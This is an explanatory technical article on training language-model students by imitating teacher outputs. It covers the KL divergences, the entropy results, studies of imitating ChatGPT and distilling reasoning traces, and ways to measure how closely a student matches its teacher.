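# Distillation by imitation: how closely students copy their teachers, and what that costs in diversity and robustness

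## What distillation by imitation is and what it is said to cost

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form for language models, called distillation by imitation, the teacher writes responses to a large set of prompts, and training makes the student more likely to write those responses. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

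Distillation is a standard tool in AI research, and the dispute over it, as Mint reported from a Reuters account, concerns developers who extract capabilities from closed models without permission. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) treats such extraction as a growing challenge to the American lead in frontier models. A separate, technical complaint is that students copy their teachers too closely, which makes them less varied and more brittle. This complaint applies even when the teacher's owner does not object to the distillation.

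### Next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, while a temperature near zero makes the most likely token almost certain to be drawn.

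The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model can give one token a high probability at every step and still produce varied responses. For example, a model that gives probability 0.9 to one token at each of twenty steps will write that exact twenty-token response only about 12% of the time.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. The methods below usually come after that.

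### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation, though they credit the basic strategy to earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A large model, or an average of many models, predicted well but needed too much computation to offer to many users. They noticed that the probabilities such a model assigns to wrong answers carry information. For a picture of a BMW, an image classifier may assign a very low probability to "garbage truck", but a far lower one to "carrot". So they trained a small model on the large model's full set of probabilities ("soft targets"), with the temperature raised so that the small probabilities counted for more.

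On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Distillation was therefore first known for passing on the ability to generalise, nearly the opposite of the present complaint.

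One way to distill a language model is to train the student on fixed text to reproduce the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each token position. This requires access to those probabilities.

Fine-tuning a student on its teacher's text requires only the text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this method for machine translation. Kim and Rush ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept its highest-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on these as if they were the correct answers. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. They acknowledged that the method was an approximation. Ideally, the student would learn from every translation the teacher might produce, weighted by its probability, but there are too many to sum over. The single translation they used held, on average,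 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English.

Developers now mostly use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces, which are full written responses, including reasoning steps where available. They often sample the traces instead of searching for the best one. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that sampled traces give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so fine-tuning on them has the same objective as matching probabilities. This holds on average, but with one trace per prompt, the student sees only one sample of how the teacher might respond to each prompt.

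Both methods train the student on text that it did not write. When people use the student, it has to continue from its own words, and Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) argue in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that an early mistake can then lead it further and further from anything it met in training. They propose on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities score each token. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe this method as increasingly common and cite public reports on three model families, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that even a capable teacher can give poor guidance after a student's faulty opening. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, often with extra information such as a worked solution in its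 prompt.

### Two kinds of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. The model writes several attempts at each question, and each attempt receives a fixed positive reward if its answer is correct and zero otherwise. An update then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes repeating this process over many questions. The method suits mathematics and code. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, correct attempts may be rare, so the model has to find them in a huge space of possible responses before it can learn from them.

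Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used for tasks where no program can check the answer. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then generates its own responses and learns to produce ones that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model only estimates people's preferences from noisy judgements.

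### One question under each method

Suppose the question is "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" The correct answer is 11. A student that adds before it multiplies gets 21.

| Method | Text used in training | What the method rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | The teacher's trace: "Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6. Add 5. The answer is 11." | High probability for exactly these tokens. An equally sound trace in other words earns no credit. |
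| Matching token probabilities | The same trace | The teacher's whole spread of probabilities at each position, including openings it might have used instead |
| On-policy distillation | The student's attempt: "Add 5 and 2 to get 7. Multiply by 3. The answer is 21." | Each token that the teacher finds likely at that point. "Add" scores badly. |
| RLVR | The same attempt | An answer of 11, by any route. This attempt earns zero as a whole. |
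| RLHF | The same attempt | A high score from the reward model, which will probably favour a correct and clear explanation over a bare "11" |

The zero reward under RLVR gives the student very little information. As Thinking Machines Lab observes of a similar case, the student learns that 21 is wrong but not whether it mistook the order of operations or made an arithmetic error. On-policy distillation locates the error. In an example from the same post, a student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as a pure counting problem. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin this wrong line of thought but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the preceding tokens.

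RLVR gives the same reward to every line of reasoning that reaches 11, while fine-tuning on a trace trains the model to reproduce only the one in that trace. Much of the intuition behind the complaint about distillation comes from this difference. But even with equal rewards, the model may stop using some lines of reasoning, because an update can only reinforce attempts that the model happened to make.

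### Entropy and the two KL divergences

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If $q(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$, its entropy is

$$H(q) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$$

It is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two distributions, and it gives different results in the two directions. With $\pi(a)$ for the student's probability, forward KL is

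$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

and reverse KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so it becomes large when the student gives little probability to outputs the teacher often produces. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so it becomes large when the student often produces outputs to which the teacher gives little probability.

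Made-up numbers for the first token of an answer to the arithmetic question show how far the two can differ. "Multiply" and "Two" (as in "Two threes are six") can both begin a correct solution, while "Add" leads to 21.

| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiply" | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| "Two" | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "Add" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.78 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
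| Forward KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The broad student is the better copy when measured by forward KL, although it starts with a wrong opening 40% of the time. The narrow student is better when measured by reverse KL, although it almost never uses one of the two good openings. A student able to match the teacher exactly would score zero on both, so the choice of measure matters when the student cannot do so. When Agarwal and colleagues moved from forward towards reverse KL in on-policy distillation, the students' summaries became less diverse.

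Distillation by imitation sits on the forward side. The usual training loss for matching probabilities is the cross-entropy, which splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log\pi(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The teacher does not change during training, so its entropy is constant and lowering the loss lowers forward KL. Fine-tuning on sampled traces also lowers forward KL on average. According to Thinking Machines Lab, reinforcement learning generally optimises a form of reverse KL over whole responses.

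### The claim

The claim is that a student trained on a teacher's outputs copies the teacher closely, so it gives less varied responses and copes less well with unfamiliar conditions than a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

Forward KL favours coverage and reverse KL favours concentration, so from the formulas alone one would expect reinforcement learning to narrow a student more than imitation does. If imitation narrows it more, there must be another cause, such as a teacher that was already narrow or the small number of traces the student sees.

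There is some evidence that distillation reduces diversity. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state that distillation can make models more alike and worse at handling complex or novel tasks, though they measure only resemblance, not robustness. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compare several versions of Olmo 3, an open model, that were trained from the same base model. Fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lost 7%.

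Part of this large gap may reflect how little the RLVR versions changed on some tasks. In creative writing, they kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half their comparisons with it, which suggests they improved little. The final version of the trace-trained model, after further training, won more than 97%. The RLVR result also cannot be assumed to hold for reinforcement learning in general. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF reduces diversity.

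### What "diversity" and "robustness" can mean

Response diversity is how much one model's responses to the same prompt differ from each other. If a model writes sixteen stories from one prompt and they all have the same plot, its responses have little diversity of meaning, even if they contain many distinct words.

Diversity across prompts means that responses to different prompts differ as they should. A model can have it while giving one fixed answer to each question, and can lack it while varying its wording each time, for example if it writes a five-paragraph essay on every subject. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF lowered diversity both across prompts and among responses to the same prompt.

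The third sense involves comparing models with each other. Homogenisation means that different models give similar responses to the same prompt, and this is the main concern of Lee and colleagues. It does not imply low response diversity, or vice versa. Two perfect students of one varied teacher would each give varied responses, yet nobody could tell the students apart. Ten models that each repeated a single answer, different from the other models' answers, would have no response diversity and no homogenisation.

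Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give strongly similar responses. They named contamination from synthetic data among the possible causes. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the size of the effect. They object that the earlier paper compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, although any two answers to the same prompt will share a good deal. Under their stricter comparison, much of the similarity disappeared, but some remained.

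Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs, tasks or conditions differ from those in training. The mildest test changes the input but not the task, for example by rewording the arithmetic question, swapping its numbers or adding an irrelevant sentence. A harder test sets a new task, such as a programming problem for a student trained only on mathematics. A third kind uses adversarial prompts, which are designed to make the model fail or break its rules. A student could easily pass the first test and fail the last, so the claim that a student is "less robust" is unclear unless the test is specified.

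When a student generates text, its own mistakes can also put it in unfamiliar situations, even if nothing else changes. If it mistakenly writes "Add 5 and 2 to get 7" and its teacher never made that mistake, the teacher's traces will contain no example of how to recover from it.

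## Why a student trained on a teacher's outputs copies them

In supervised fine-tuning on traces, the loss depends only on the probability the student assigns to the teacher's text, with no separate test of whether a response is good.

### What the loss scores

Let $y_t$ be the teacher's token at position $t$ of a trace, and let $\pi$ be the student's distribution over the next token, given the prompt and the teacher's text so far. The loss at that position is $-\log \pi(y_t)$, and training lowers its average over every position in every trace. Because the softmax makes $\log \pi(y_t)$ equal to the logit of $y_t$ minus the log of a sum over all tokens, the gradient takes a simple form, which *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives as

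$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a) - \mathbf{1}[a = y_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the teacher's token and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

The last column below shows the broad student from the arithmetic example after one update on a teacher's trace that begins with "Multiply". For simplicity, we assume that the update changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1.

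| Opening | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiply" | 0.300 | −0.70 | 0.552 |
| "Two" | 0.300 | +0.30 | 0.203 |
| "Add" | 0.400 | +0.40 | 0.245 |

"Two" begins an equally sound solution, but it loses about a third of its probability, much like the faulty "Add", because the loss does not distinguish between them. If training used the teacher's full probabilities, the gradient would be $\pi(a) - q(a)$. This is negative for "Two" (0.30 − 0.49), so its probability would rise.

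Training gives every token in a trace equal weight. If each word, number and full stop is one token, the trace "Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6. Add 5. The answer is 11." has sixteen tokens, of which one is the answer and fifteen are the working and phrasing. Line breaks and list markers are tokens too, so the student also learns layout, and it learns length from the marker that ends each response. Habits of style tend to get more training than individual facts because they recur in more traces. If a teacher opens most of its answers with an overview, most traces train the student to do the same, whereas a given fact may appear in only one trace.

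The gradient on a token's logit shrinks only as the student's probability for that token approaches 1. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. Unless training on other traces lowers the probability, it keeps rising until the student would write the teacher's token almost every time.

### The same update as reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can also be written as a kind of reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to see what it fails to reward. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes it as learning from someone else's attempts, with the same positive credit for every token the teacher wrote. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, go a step further and rewrite the update as if the student had made the attempts itself. If $y^*$ is the teacher's trace, the direction in which training moves the student is

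$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y)}\;\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\;\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

On the right, the student samples a response $y$. The reward is 1 if $y$ matches the trace exactly and 0 otherwise, and a weight of $1/\pi(y)$ makes up for how rarely a match occurs.

Suppose that in 1,000 attempts, a student would write the teacher's exact trace once and other correct solutions 600 times. RLVR would reward all 601 correct attempts, while imitation rewards only the exact copy, with a weight of 1,000. *GFT* (2026), which derives the same equivalence, calls imitation a degenerate case of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

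Wu and colleagues attribute fine-tuned models' poor generalisation to the weight, which becomes very large when the student gives the trace a low probability. To correct this, they multiply the loss at each token by the student's own probability for that token. This would shrink the push on "Multiply" in the table above from 0.70 to 0.21. They trained several models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 after fine-tuning with the modified loss. On the olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 15.9 to 12.6.

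These gains are large, but the explanation for them is less secure. The weight of 1,000 is cancelled out by the rarity of the match, and the gradient table shows that no token pushes a logit by more than 1. Wu and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1, where a model that spreads its probability widely is more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. A method that favours tokens that already have high probability under the student probably sharpens its distribution, and some of the improvement may come from that instead. If so, the remedy would reduce copying without preserving variety.

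*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that after the rewriting, the preceding text still comes from the demonstration, even when the next token counts as the student's own choice.

### One trace per prompt, repeated epochs, few teachers

A hundred traces for the arithmetic question would train the student to open with "Multiply" and "Two" about equally often. With only one trace, the training target assigns probability 1 to that trace's opening.

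Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish the effect of this sampling on the spread of a single student's responses from its effect on how much separately trained students disagree. They report that distillation from one response per prompt reduces the spread within each student but leaves considerable disagreement between students. In a simpler case, they added random noise to the outputs of a model that predicts house prices and trained 1,000 students at each noise level. The students disagreed because each had fitted the particular noisy outputs it received. In linear regression, this disagreement grew in proportion to the variance of the noise, and in small neural networks it grew faster. A regression student outputs one number for each input, so this experiment cannot show a loss of variety within a student, which is the effect that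 matters here for language models.

Training on one trace per prompt need not make a student's outputs less varied if many of the prompts are similar. Suppose a teacher writes one trace for each of 10,000 arithmetic questions, and about half the traces open with "Multiply" and half with "Two". A student that treats the questions as similar will learn to use both openings, but one that memorises the opening for each question will not, at least on those questions.

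Training on the same traces for several epochs makes memorising more likely. On the first pass, every trace is new, so the student can only predict it by learning how the teacher tends to write. On later passes, it can also lower the loss by recalling the particular trace. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared more passes with more data, using long reasoning traces and the same amount of compute. More passes gave better performance, and the gains levelled off when the student predicted nearly every token of its training traces correctly. Developers therefore have a good reason to train that far. Once the student predicts the traces this well, training no longer pushes it to keep alternative continuations likely, though this does not by itself make its responses to new prompts narrow.

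The number of teachers matters because the student's target is the mixture of all the traces. With a single teacher, the target consists entirely of that teacher's habits. If one teacher nearly always begins with "Multiply" and another with "Two", an equal mix of their traces puts both openings in the target. But a second teacher adds variety only if it writes differently from the first, and many open models share an origin. In one set of experiments in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) used three Qwen3 models of different sizes as teachers. All three had been distilled from the same larger models, and their entropies on their own responses were almost equal.

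### Why the student is more spread out than its target

So far, everything suggests that imitation should make a student narrow. Zucchet and Linderman's main result points the other way. They prove that when training with forward KL has reached an optimum,

$$\bar H(\pi) = \bar H(q) + \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

where the bars denote averages over all the contexts in the training data, a context being a prompt plus the text so far. The student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus whatever divergence remains between them. Since KL divergence is never negative, the student cannot be narrower than the teacher on average, and any failure to match the teacher shows up as extra spread.

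The proof relies on one property of language models, which is that training can scale all the logits up or down together. Scaling them up makes the student more confident everywhere, and scaling them down makes it less so. With $Z$ for the sum in the softmax, the student's entropy and its loss in a given context are

$$H(\pi) = \log Z - \sum_a \pi(a) z_a, \qquad -\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) = \log Z - \sum_a q(a) z_a$$

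Subtracting the loss from the student's entropy leaves $\sum_a \pi(a) z_a - \sum_a q(a) z_a$, which is the rate at which the loss falls as all the logits grow by the same factor. At an optimum, this rate must average zero, because otherwise a slightly more or less confident student would have a lower average loss. The student's average entropy therefore equals its average loss, which is the teacher's average entropy plus the average forward KL.

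An example, which is not from the paper, shows where the extra entropy comes from. Suppose there are two contexts and two possible tokens. The teacher's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) in the first context and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. The student is too limited to tell the contexts apart, so it has to use one distribution for both. Its best choice is the average, (0.5, 0.5).

| | Average per context, in nats |
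|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy | 0.325 |
| Forward KL from teacher to student | 0.368 |
| Student's entropy | 0.693 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.) If the student had used (0.9, 0.1) in both contexts, it would have been as confident as the teacher, but right in one context and badly wrong in the other. Its average loss would have been 1.204 instead of 0.693. Forward KL penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a student unable to match its teacher gets a lower loss by hedging.

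This added variety is undesirable because, in each context, the student now picks the teacher's unlikely token half the time instead of a tenth of the time. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about small students, whose distributions can become too diffuse when they are trained to cover everything the teacher might write. With reverse KL, entropy is not guaranteed to stay as high and usually falls.

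The identity is also an average over contexts, so a student can be narrower than its teacher in some contexts as long as it is wider in others. Zucchet and Linderman show that the identity holds in each context separately only if training can adjust the student's confidence in one context without affecting the others.

The more important limit is that, in fine-tuning on text, $q$ is the distribution in the training data, which may differ from the distribution of the model that wrote it. With one trace per prompt, almost every long context occurs only once, so the entropy of the target there is zero. A student that has memorised the traces might give each recorded token a probability of 0.99. Its entropy is then slightly above the target's, as the theorem requires, but far below the 0.78 nats of the teacher in the arithmetic example, which split its probability between two openings. The theorem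 therefore does not rule out a student with much lower entropy than the model it imitates when there are too few traces or too many epochs.

### The check on OLMo 2

Researchers seldom know the probabilities that generated a training text, so Zucchet and Linderman tested a version of the identity that doesn't require them, in which average entropy equals average loss. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released the training data and copies of the models saved at different stages. For each model size, they measured both quantities on pretraining text and on fine-tuning text, before and after supervised fine-tuning.

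The two quantities matched closely on the data that each model was last trained on, even though developers normally stop training before a model has fully converged. They also matched for pretrained models on fine-tuning text the models had not yet trained on, a case the theorem does not cover. They did not match for fine-tuned models on pretraining text. In eight models from another open family, Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the quantities also matched at the end of pretraining.

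The check supports the claim that, on text from the training data, these models spread their probability across options about as much as their error rate warrants. It does not measure the teacher's entropy separately from the remaining divergence. It also does not show whether the claim holds for text a student generates itself, where its mistakes can build up.

### Why entropy still falls during fine-tuning

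Zucchet and Linderman found that fine-tuning lowered entropy everywhere they measured it, even though it uses forward KL. This doesn't contradict the identity, which compares the student with its target rather than with the model the student started from. Fine-tuning text has low entropy because it consists of tidy responses in a consistent format, while pretraining text comes from millions of writers with different purposes.

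Suppose that a base model's average entropy on a set of prompts is 1.20 nats, that the teacher's is 0.30 and that training ends with a divergence of 0.10. The student's entropy will be 0.40, which is a third higher than the teacher's and a third of the base model's. Distillation therefore leaves the student with more diversity than the teacher but much less than the base model. The loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured is relative to the base model.

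On this account, students become less varied mainly because the outputs they imitate are narrow. Forward KL pulls the student towards that narrow target but stops it from becoming any narrower than the target. A student trained on enough traces per prompt from a varied teacher should keep most of the teacher's variety.

### Style without substance: imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known evidence that imitation is superficial comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which tested how much small open models learned from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's responses. In the months after ChatGPT appeared, developers were reporting that models trained this way were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

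"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA, an open model from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion. Most of the training text came from conversations with ChatGPT, on a wide range of subjects, that people had posted online. The students trained on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, in a single pass. About 70 crowd workers then compared their responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

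Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the students matched ChatGPT's style. The last column below gives the score of a second ChatGPT response to the same prompt, which is about the closest match a copy could be expected to achieve.

| Compared with a ChatGPT response | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
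| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, a student's response matched the layout of ChatGPT's response nearly as often as a second ChatGPT response did. Most of the change came in the first 20 million tokens. The students also became less toxic and began to decline requests the way ChatGPT does.

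The students' knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% of questions correctly before the training and 15% after it, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The smaller LLaMA fell from 17% to 10%. In one example, a student answered a technical question about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. The crowd workers were not experts and had often judged answers by their confidence and format.

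One would expect this pattern from the loss. Layout and tone recur in every conversation, so a student can learn them from a modest amount of text. But facts seldom recur, and a hundred thousand miscellaneous conversations cover very few of the facts in any test.

Imitation can also improve a student's factual accuracy when the teacher's outputs cover the task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, then trained students only on those. The larger student's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT, and the smaller one's rose from 17% to 22%. The "false promise" in the paper's title was that a small, general set of conversations could give a weak model the abilities of a strong one. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models,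 but left open whether reinforcement learning or better-chosen data might do more than plain imitation.

### What reasoning traces changed

Later work has shown that fine-tuning can pass on more than style. DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on long reasoning traces from its R1 model and greatly improved their reasoning, as Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*. A reasoning trace includes the intermediate steps, which a short chat response often omits, so a student that copies the trace token by token also practises the method.

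Liu and colleagues tested whether such students still follow their teachers on questions outside the training set or revert to how they behaved before distillation. They had three distilled models answer competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. For each sentence of the answers, they computed its probability under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if it was much more probable under the teacher than under the original student. If those two probabilities were close but distillation had changed the student's, usually by raising it, they called the sentence "boosted".

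Averaged across positions in the responses, these two kinds together made up more than 70% of sentences. Sentences attributed to the teacher were most common near the beginning, where the student analyses the question and plans its approach, and they were associated with correct answers. So the copying carried over to new questions, and it appears to have helped. When Liu and colleagues chose training examples with more teacher-like sentences, the resulting students improved, so the association is less likely to be a coincidence. The labels are only rough evidence of copying, because a strong teacher will assign any sound step a higher probability than a weak student does, whether or not the student learned that step from it.

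In LIMO-v2, boosted sentences were more common late in correct responses, but in the two smaller models they were more common in incorrect ones. Distillation had strengthened some of the students' own habits, good and bad, along with the teacher's.

Style is also harder to separate from substance in reasoning traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning alone, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the reinforcement-learning model almost never used. A "wait" can be a copied mannerism or the start of a check that catches an error. The distilled model did often revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, so it seems to have reasoned more flexibly than the other model in this comparison.

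The newer results are consistent with much of the 2023 account. Reasoning traces for mathematics concentrate on one kind of task, so they are more like the targeted question set that worked for Gudibande and colleagues than the general conversations that did not. The quality of the base model also still matters. Liu and colleagues report that, in the LIMO-v2 work, a few well-chosen traces were enough for a model that already had the relevant knowledge, but the same method failed on models of around 7 billion parameters.

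## How to measure how closely a student imitates its teacher

Training a student on its teacher's traces pushes it towards the teacher's words but does not guarantee a close match. The closeness of the match is called fidelity, and how to measure it depends on how much access an evaluator has to the models. With open models, the evaluator can see the probability of every token, but many commercial models return only text, so the evaluator has to compare finished responses.

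### With access to token probabilities

The most direct method gives teacher and student the same prompt and the same text so far, then compares their distributions over the next token. If $q_t$ and $\pi_t$ are the two distributions at position $t$, the usual scores over $n$ positions are

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a q_t(a) = \arg\max_a \pi_t(a)\right], \qquad \text{average KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

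Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token. It ignores all other tokens, so it can be misleading, as these made-up probabilities for the start of the arithmetic answer show.

| | "Multiply" | "Two" | "Add" | Same top token as teacher? | Forward KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | 1.20 |
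| Student B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | No | 0.001 |

Student A counts as a match even though it almost never uses one of the teacher's two good openings, while Student B counts as a mismatch despite being a nearly perfect copy. KL divergence correctly ranks Student B as closer to the teacher.

Both scores should use prompts the student has not trained on, since otherwise they partly measure memorization. They also depend on whether the models are continuing the teacher's responses or the student's. Scores on the teacher's responses show whether the student would continue as the teacher did, while scores on the student's own responses show whether it still behaves like the teacher after making mistakes. A student may do well on the first test and badly on the second.

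KL divergence also requires both models to have the same vocabulary. If they divide text into tokens differently, an evaluator can instead measure the average log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tested this score on 100 copies of a small Llama model. Half were trained on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and half on reference answers to the same questions. On a single question, the score ranked a distilled model above an independent one only about 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Added up over 500 questions, the score separated the two groups completely.

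Measuring fidelity therefore takes hundreds of prompts. But the perfect separation is probably optimistic, because each model had trained on half of the 500 questions. The independent models also had not trained on any model's reasoning, so some of the difference may reflect familiarity with step-by-step solutions in general.

### Students that failed to match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of fidelity, predates current language models. It measured agreement and KL divergence in image classifiers. On handwritten digits, a student with enough training images agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the best of many training recipes reached only 86% agreement.

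Students of the same design as their teachers also failed to match them fully, so a lack of capacity could not be the main cause. In one case, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when Stanton and colleagues set the student's initial weights part of the way towards the teacher's final ones, which showed that the student could copy the teacher closely but that ordinary training did not find that solution.

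The study's warning about accuracy also applies to language models, although its percentages do not, because language-model students usually start from a pretrained model and can learn to predict nearly every token of their training traces. Suppose three classifiers, trained separately, are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test images. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of images, because they can both be right on no more than 55% and both be wrong on no more than 5%. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, because they must both be right on at least that many. Judged by agreement, the second therefore looks like a better copy of the third than the first does, even though neither was trained to copy it.

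To separate copying from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained a control student in the same way on a different, independent teacher and measured how closely it agreed with the first teacher. The control often agreed nearly as closely as the first teacher's own student did. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later made a similar correction by subtracting the agreement of a student trained without a teacher.

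A student with higher fidelity does not necessarily perform better. Stanton and colleagues found that when student and teacher had the same design, more training images could raise their agreement while lowering the student's accuracy. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher.

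### With text only

When only text is available, the simplest score counts shared word sequences, called n-grams. This method can easily give the wrong response a higher score. The teacher's trace "Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6. Add 5. The answer is 11." contains twelve pairs of neighbouring words. The faulty attempt "Add 5 and 2 to get 7. Multiply by 3. The answer is 21." shares five of them. The response "Two threes are six, and five more makes 11" uses the teacher's method but shares none.

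Embeddings avoid some of this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the evaluator compares the lists. BERTScore does something similar word by word. But two good answers to the same question will have similar meanings whoever wrote them. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five possible teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher. Word overlap and BERTScore did barely better than chance. On one set of science questions, a student of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resembled the 70-billion-parameter version more than it resembled its own teacher.

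Grammar gave a clearer signal. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring patterns, they identified the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Students seem to pick up their teacher's sentence constructions even when they use different words.

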